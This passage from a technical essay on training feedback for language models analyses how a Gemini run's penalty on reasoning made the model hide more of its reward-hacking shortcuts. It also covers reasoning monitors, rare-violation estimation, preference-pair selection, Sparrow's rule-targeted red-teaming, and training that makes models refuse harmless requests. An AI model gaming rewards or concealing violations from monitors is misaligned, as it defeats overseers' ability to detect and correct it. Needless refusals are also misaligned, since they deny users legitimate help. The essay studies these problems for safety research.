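In the GPT-4o case, nobody had set up a test for the behaviour that got worse. Google had a penalty for the behaviour it wanted to prevent, which was taking shortcuts, a form of reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that this penalty accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning, so it also changed how openly the model discussed the shortcuts.

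Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives three measurements from the run:

| Measurement | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up by 26% |
| Hacking-related terms in the reasoning | Down by 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

A developer who monitored only the reasoning would have seen a large improvement, while the solutions suggested that the model was taking more shortcuts.

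The 61% fall is in how often certain terms appeared, and the number of openly discussed shortcuts probably fell much less. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and the total rose by 26%, as the features of the solutions did. It would have mentioned about 89 at the start and 80 at the end, a fall of 10%, while unmentioned shortcuts would have risen from 11 to 46. The model may therefore have discussed many shortcuts more briefly or in different words.

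### Why an incomplete penalty favours silence

A penalty only acts on violations that the grader detects. Suppose an honest solution succeeds half the time and earns 1 for success, while a shortcut succeeds 90% of the time. The grader subtracts 1 for each shortcut it finds. It finds 90% of the shortcuts that the reasoning mentions and 10% of those that it doesn't. The average rewards are then:

| Behaviour | Average reward |
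|---|---|
| Honest solution | 0.5 |
| Shortcut mentioned in the reasoning | 0.9 − 0.9 = 0 |
| Shortcut not mentioned | 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 |

Training makes open shortcuts less common, as the developer intended, but it also favours silent shortcuts over honest work. If this continued until a quarter of all solutions broke the rule with a silent shortcut and none contained an open one, the grader would fail only 2.5% of solutions. About 82% of groups of eight would pass in full, so the criterion would look nearly saturated. Google's run stopped well short of this, since the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts at the end.

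*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses this incentive for agents with imperfect safety monitors and argues that more training can make the agents better at evading their monitors.

Losing honest reasoning also removes a useful way to find violations. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) showed that a second language model could detect reward hacking in coding tasks by reading the first model's reasoning, and reported that this can work far better than monitoring actions and outputs alone.

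### How strong Google's evidence is

Google inferred that the penalty on the reasoning caused the fall in hacking-related terms. Its main evidence is a comparable run in which the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning. In that run, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant throughout training.

This comparison makes two other explanations less likely. A model might discuss a shortcut less once the shortcut becomes routine, or it might write shorter reasoning as training continues. Either change should also have reduced the mentions in the comparison run. Still, one pair of runs can differ by chance or for other reasons unrelated to the penalty.

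The 26% rise is harder to attribute to the penalty. Shortcuts may have become more common because they earned more task reward, in which case the model might have taken just as many without the penalty. The share of silent shortcuts also depends on how accurately Google could recognise a shortcut from the solution alone. Any honest solutions that its method wrongly flagged would count as silent shortcuts, because their reasoning had no shortcut to mention. A constant error rate couldn't easily explain why the share tripled, but it could make both percentages too high.

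The effect of the same penalty may also differ between models. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, points out that Gemini models generally have more control over what they write in their reasoning than OpenAI's models do. A model with less control might be less able to leave shortcuts out of its reasoning.

Dragan and Popa give the run as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. The run's figures support that policy, although they don't show how much penalising only the solutions would have reduced the shortcuts.

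### Checks outside the reward

Both companies could have learned more during training from measurements that didn't feed into the reward. OpenAI could have given each version of the model a set of weak plans and false beliefs and counted how often it endorsed them. Google needed a check based on the solutions, because the reasoning became less informative as training went on.

*SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, by a Google DeepMind team, describes tests of this kind. In one, a model has to make a program faster, and a script that the model can't edit times the program. Another language model, an autorater, then checks how often the model cheated. Separate tests measure unsafe answers to harmful requests and refusals of harmless ones. The team also ran autoraters on the model's reasoning and responses for 50,000 anonymised user prompts, and warns that many of the flagged cases were probably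 false alarms.

False alarms make small changes hard to detect. An autorater that wrongly flags 1% of responses raises about 500 false alarms in a sample of 50,000. If real violations increase from 0.1% to 0.2% of responses, that adds only 50 flags, which is within the normal variation between two such samples. Someone would have to read the flagged responses to tell whether the model had got worse.

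A team can also test whether an idle-looking reward still matters by copying the model partway through training and continuing with two versions, one with the reward and one without it. The results mean little without a separate measure of violations:

| Why the reward rarely produces a signal | Violations found by a separate test | What happens when the team removes the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else in training encourages violations | Rare | They stay rare |
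| The reward is restraining another pressure | Rare | They become more common |
| The grader misses the violations | Common | They stay common, and the model may mention them more |

If the team looked only at the grader's verdicts, it could mistake the third case for the first. Google's comparison run resembles this test because it removed the pressure on the reasoning, and hacking-related terms no longer declined.

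OpenAI could have used the same method to test the new signal by training one version with all the changes and another with all of them except the thumbs ratings. It would also have needed a version trained without the primary signal to find out whether that signal had been restraining sycophancy. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Such measurements could help a team decide which rewards to test first.

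A short comparison can miss a restraint on very rare behaviour, because it might end before either version breaks the rule. The team would learn more from prompts that make the model more likely to break the rule, such as tasks where a shortcut is easy and an honest solution is hard.

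## Choosing which feedback to collect next

Counting violations separately costs money because people charge for every label. A judge model reliable enough for a serious rule also takes time and computation. If a team can afford 1,000 labels and its model breaks a rule once in 1,000 responses, what the team learns depends on which responses it checks.

### What 1,000 labels buy

If 0.1% of responses contain a violation and the team labels one response to each of 1,000 randomly chosen prompts, it should expect to find one violation. The chance of finding none is 0.999^1000, or about 37%. Training on random prompts has the same difficulty. If every prompt is equally likely to produce a violation, 0.999^8, or about 99.2%, of groups of eight responses contain none.

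A sample with no violations is also limited evidence. If none of n responses contains a violation, the team can be 95% confident only that the violation rate is below about 3/n, because a rate of 3/n would produce such a sample about 5% of the time. A thousand responses with no violations are therefore compatible with a rate of three per 1,000.

Now suppose that all the violations come from 2% of users' prompts, such as questions about giving medicines to children, and that the model breaks the rule in one of every 20 responses to them. If the team uses all its labels on responses to these prompts, it should find about 50 violations. About 34% of groups of eight responses would include both compliant responses and violations, compared with less than 1% for random prompts.

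The raw result, 5%, is 50 times the rate in ordinary use. To correct it, the team multiplies each violation by an *importance weight*, which is how often a prompt occurs in ordinary use divided by how often the team sampled it. The chosen prompts make up 2% of ordinary use and 100% of the sample, so the weight is 0.02:

50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.001

This estimate has a standard error of about 0.00014, compared with 0.001 for a random sample of the same size. Random sampling would need roughly 53,000 labels to be as precise.

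The team can find the weight by sorting ordinary prompts into topics, without labelling any responses. But the team has to be right about which prompts lead to violations. If the model also breaks the rule once in 2,000 responses to other prompts, the true rate is almost 1.5 per 1,000, and the targeted labels miss about a third of the violations.

### Predicting pass rates before sampling

DAPO samples a group of responses for each prompt, then discards the groups that provide no training signal. Predicting which prompts will produce groups with mixed rewards takes less compute.

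*Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (Koyluoglu, 2026) reports the most thorough test. Before training, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered each of 37,970 maths problems eight times. The method sorts the problems into nine bins by the number of correct answers. For each bin, it estimates how much rewards vary among answers to the same problem, and how uncertain that estimate is. To choose a problem, it randomly draws a plausible value of this variation for each bin, then picks any problem from the bin with the highest value. It then uses the new rewards to update that bin's estimate, and makes the other bins' estimates slightly more uncertain.

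Koyluoglu ran 168 training runs with ten combinations of batch and group size, and tuned the learning rate separately for each method. The method's best accuracy on held-out problems was 42.9%, compared with 41.6% for random prompts and 37.5% before training. It beat random prompts in seven of the ten combinations. All three combinations in which it lost used only four prompts per step.

Avoiding silent groups doesn't seem to explain the gain. The method removed between 55% and 96% of them, but the share removed did not correlate with the improvement in accuracy. The variety of difficulty within a step correlated with that improvement at 0.88. However, when Koyluoglu increased that variety directly, accuracy rose much less than expected from the correlation, so variety may only be a sign of something else that helps.

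Sha, Zhai and Zhao (2026), in *ThinkPrior*, also found that having fewer silent groups doesn't necessarily mean a better model. They had a 3-billion-parameter model answer 250 maths problems and used its pass rates as initial estimates for a 7-billion-parameter model. Over sixteen runs, these estimates cut silent groups in the first ten steps by 55% compared with starting from no information. Accuracy rose by 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from −2.2 to 3.5.

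Other methods learn pass rates only from the training rollouts. *Can Prompt Difficulty be Online Predicted for Accelerating RL Finetuning* (2025) reports that its method, MoPPS, matched DAPO's dynamic sampling with 21% of the rollouts. But MoPPS needs time to learn, and in Sha and colleagues' comparison, which used only three runs of each method, it had more silent groups than random selection over the first ten steps.

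The initial sorting can require generating more answers than the training does. Koyluoglu's model generated about 304,000 answers for the sorting, while the largest of the 168 training runs used 32,000 rollouts. A team can reuse the sorting across runs, and a simple filter gives part of the benefit. With eight prompts per step and groups of eight, dropping the problems that the untrained model always or never solved gave an accuracy of 41.2%, compared with 40.2% for random prompts and 42.3% for the full method.

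Sorting prompts this way wouldn't work for a rarely broken rule. Among prompts that produce a violation in 1 of 20 responses, 66% would show no violations in eight responses, so most of the risky prompts would land in the same bin as the safe ones. The team would need to recognise risky prompts by their content or sample them many more times.

### Choosing pairs of responses to compare

When people compare responses, the team can also choose which pairs they see, which is called *active preference learning*. A natural option is to choose pairs on which the reward model is uncertain, but it may be uncertain either because it hasn't learned about comparisons of this kind or because people disagree about them. *RewardUQ* (2026) uses the standard terms for these two kinds of uncertainty: *epistemic* for missing knowledge and *aleatoric* for randomness that more data can't remove.

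Training several reward models helps separate uncertainty that a label can reduce from uncertainty that it can't. Suppose one model gives response A a 10% chance of winning and another gives it 90%. Their average is 50%, which has 1 bit of uncertainty. Each model's own prediction has only 0.47 bits, so a label provides the other 0.53 bits, on average, as information about which model is right. If both models give A a 50% chance, the average still has 1 bit of uncertainty, but a label provides no information about which model is right.

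*Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026) tested this in image classification, using a setup in which the researchers could calculate the two kinds of uncertainty exactly. Choosing images by what the model had not yet learned reached the same intermediate accuracy with 47.8% fewer labels than choosing by total uncertainty.

In *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues found diverging preferences in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in another, where several people had judged each pair of responses. Most of the disagreements came from taste or unclear prompts, and a minority from errors in the responses. Standard reward models still gave decisive scores on these pairs, so a single model's confidence doesn't reliably indicate whether people agree.

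Extra labels on such a pair mainly measure how opinions are split. *JUCAL* (2026) suggests collecting more information about each case when uncertainty is inherent. For a preference label, that could mean recording what the user wanted the answer for. Some disagreements are about whether a model should refuse at all, and the developer has to settle those by deciding on a policy.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, compared ways of choosing pairs. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote responses, and a set of small reward models predicted each response's quality and their own uncertainty. The method under test chose two responses, a judge model picked the better one, and the reward models learned from the result. The researchers then used each finished dataset to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model directly on the preferences and, separately, to train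 a new reward model. The table shows the gains over the starting model in percentage points:

| How the pair was chosen | Fine-tuned model, four benchmarks | Reward model, RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Greatest uncertainty (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Large predicted gap in quality (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Always a small and a large Qwen3 model, no judge | 13.7 | 10.0 |

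Choosing the most uncertain pairs produced a worse fine-tuned model than choosing at random. InfoMax selects pairs based on what the reward models haven't learned, so human disagreement can't fully explain this result. A pair that greatly improves the reward model may contain two similar answers, and then the policy gains little from learning to prefer one of them. When pairs were chosen for a large gap between the two answers, 5,000 to 10,000 labels produced better fine-tuned models than 60,000 labels on random pairs.

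The last row complicates this result, because always preferring the large model's answer to the small one's required no labels and gave the best fine-tuned model, though a poor reward model. Much of the benefit for fine-tuning therefore comes from a clear contrast between answers, regardless of who provides it. The rejected answers may also show mistakes that the trained model would never make, as with failures that a team constructs on purpose.

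*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues the opposite, that near-ties are the most informative pairs. The two views needn't conflict, because that paper is about fitting a reward model. A reward model for an already good policy has to rank good answers correctly, and pairs with an obvious winner don't test that.

The gains from selection also depend on how varied the candidates are. In *Random Is Hard to Beat*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on pairs of the models' own responses. They chose prompts on which the model was uncertain, then the response pairs with the largest predicted gap. This barely improved win rates over random pairs, and each cycle of selection and training took about 20 times as long. Selection did help one 2-billion-parameter model, whose general ability sometimes collapsed after training on random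 pairs. Responses from a pool of 30 models differ much more in quality than responses from a single model, which probably explains part of the difference between these results and Melikidze and colleagues'.

In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had much more success with a model's own responses. Their 9-billion-parameter model needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the results of 200,000, though another reward model simulated all the human choices. Only part of the gain comes from choosing pairs, because their method also updated the policy and the reward model continuously and changed the training rule to keep long runs stable.

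### Asking people to break one rule

A third approach is to look for violations of a particular rule. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022) describes how DeepMind did this with Sparrow, a chatbot that could search the web. DeepMind wrote 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", then asked each rater to try to get the chatbot to break one of them and record whether it did. DeepMind used these labels to train a model that predicts whether a conversation breaks a given rule, and made its predictions part of Sparrow's reward.

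To test whether naming a rule helps raters elicit violations, the researchers collected 538 conversations in which raters tried to make the model break one specific rule and 540 in which they tried to elicit anything harmful. Two other raters then checked each conversation against every rule. Raters given a specific rule got the model to break it more often than raters on the general task did. The difference was especially large for rules that seldom occur to people, such as the one on financial advice, even though the instructions for the general task listed all the rules.

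Specific rules also made the labels more useful. Raters agreed more when they judged specific rules (0.53) than when they judged harm in general (0.37), on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A classifier given the rule along with the conversation scored 0.85 at detecting violations, compared with 0.77 for a general safety classifier and 0.5 for guessing. With half the training data, the rule-based classifier still scored 0.81.

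At least 19 of 566 general probing conversations revealed harms that no specific rule covered. A team that spent its whole budget on known rules would probably have missed most of these harms.

The final Sparrow model broke the targeted rule in 8% of probing conversations. It did worse on rules with less data, including those on insults, stereotypes and medical advice. The team had collected less data for these rules partly to protect raters from distressing material. Sparrow also retrieved web pages that supported bad answers on some of these topics, so limited data may not be the only cause.

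### Estimating the rate in ordinary use

Nobody can convert Sparrow's 8% into a rate for ordinary users, because nobody knows how much more likely the raters made each violation. As *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out, finding a failure isn't the same as estimating its probability. But if another language model does the targeting instead of raters, a team can calculate the importance weights exactly.

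Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied this problem in small models by searching for inputs that lead to a rare output. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, keep the prompt fixed and sample responses from a second model that gives harmful answers more often. If p(x) is the probability of response x under the model being tested, q(x) is its probability under the second model, and h(x) is 1 for a harmful response and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

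average of h(x) × p(x) / q(x)

This estimate is correct on average if the second model can produce every response that the tested model can. It matched estimates from ordinary sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer responses, and about 500 responses were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

Angell and colleagues also showed that sampling one response per prompt can miss most of the prompts that a model sometimes answers harmfully. They gave five models 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it answered each one once, and at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of them when it answered each one 10,000 times. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

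Judge errors could inflate these figures. A judge that wrongly flags one safe answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63% of the requests even if every answer were safe. But the same judge flagged answers to only 17.9% of the requests for Olmo, so errors can explain most of Llama's 74.0% only if the judge wrongly flags Llama's answers far more often.

The other unknown is which prompts users will send. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure how likely each test prompt is to produce a bad response, then extrapolate from the ten riskiest. They used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to predict the highest risk among 10,000 to 90,000 new ones. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual risk 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The test prompts came from the same source as the new ones, which a developer can't guarantee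 before release.

Importance weights can also fail badly if the second model rarely produces some of the violations. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this under-coverage. Suppose a violation has a probability of 1 in 2,000 under the tested model but 1 in a million under the second model. Its weight is 500. A sample of 1,000 responses from the second model will almost certainly not contain it, and the estimate will be too low. If it does appear once, it will add 50 percentage points to the estimate.

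### Norms that selection neglects

The main objection to choosing feedback for its contrast is that important norms often produce no contrast. If a team picks prompts in proportion to their chance of giving a mixed group, a criterion that half of responses pass gets about 124 prompts for every one given to a rule broken once in 1,000 responses. The rule's share should grow if the model starts breaking it more often, but the team estimates the chance of a mixed group from the prompts it samples, and it has almost stopped sampling prompts that test the rule.

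Selection also fills the data with unusual prompts. In the example of medicines for children, questions that make up 2% of ordinary use become the whole sample. A model trained on that sample may apply the caution those questions need to harmless ones, just as training mainly on harmful requests has made models refuse harmless ones.

Maths experiments give the first concern some support. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) reports that models gradually forgot easy problems during long training on hard ones. *Shorter but not Worse* (2025) finds that easy problems, which developers usually discard, can keep a model's reasoning short. Developers who judged those problems only by their correctness signal would have missed this benefit.

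Koyluoglu's results are more reassuring. On the easiest third of the held-out problems, accuracy was 0.28 points higher with the selection method than with random prompts. But the method still drew on easy problems. In the combination Koyluoglu examined most closely, the untrained model had solved 22% of the prompts it selected at least five times out of eight. None of these studies tracked a safety rule that the model rarely broke.

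### Quotas, audits and weights

A team can set aside part of its budget for prompts that its selection method would skip. Sparrow's results suggest reserving some labels for each important rule and some for general probing. At the rate Glaese and colleagues found, 200 general probes would reveal about seven harms that no rule covered.

A quota of random prompts also makes importance weights safer. Suppose the team spends 500 labels on the risky 2% of prompts and 500 on random ones. The risky prompts then have a weight of about 0.04 and all the others a weight of 2. If every violation comes from the risky prompts, the standard error rises only from 0.00014 to 0.0002. If some come from other prompts, the estimate is still correct on average, though most samples this small would contain none of them. One such violation would add 0.002 to the estimate, and the team would learn that its set of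 risky prompts was too narrow.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, apply the same idea to partly written responses. Suppose a model has begun 100 responses, 98 that look harmless and two that look risky. The method replaces them with 50 copies of harmless beginnings and 50 of risky ones, and the model continues each copy separately. Each harmless copy gets a weight of 0.98/50 and each risky copy 0.02/50, so the two kinds keep their original total weights. If only five copies end in violations, all of them risky, the estimated rate is 5 × 0.0004, or 0.2%. The method keeps at least one copy in every group of beginnings. Poor grouping makes the estimate less precise, but it is still correct on average.

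Regular audits of saturated criteria can catch a decline that the selection method no longer measures. Suppose the model starts breaking the rule in half of its responses to the risky prompts, which raises the overall violation rate from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. An audit of 40 responses to those prompts would find about 20 violations instead of two. With random prompts, the team would need 300 responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Someone should also read some of the responses that pass, in case the judge misses violations.

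Koyluoglu's method has a kind of built-in audit, because a neglected bin's estimate becomes more uncertain until the method tries that bin again. But the uncertainty grows slowly. With the published settings, the standard deviation of a neglected estimate takes 750 steps to grow from 0.05 to its maximum of 0.1, and the main runs lasted only 250 steps. A fixed schedule of checks would be safer for a serious rule.

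Choosing a weight takes more care in training than in measurement. If the team multiplies the updates from its targeted prompts by 0.02, those prompts have the same expected influence as they would in ordinary use, with less noise. This keeps unusual prompts from dominating, but it also removes the stronger push against violations that the team may have wanted. To keep that push, the team can use a larger weight in training and still use 0.02 to estimate the violation rate. Under GRPO, the weight has to multiply the advantages, because normalization would cancel a weight on a group's rewards.
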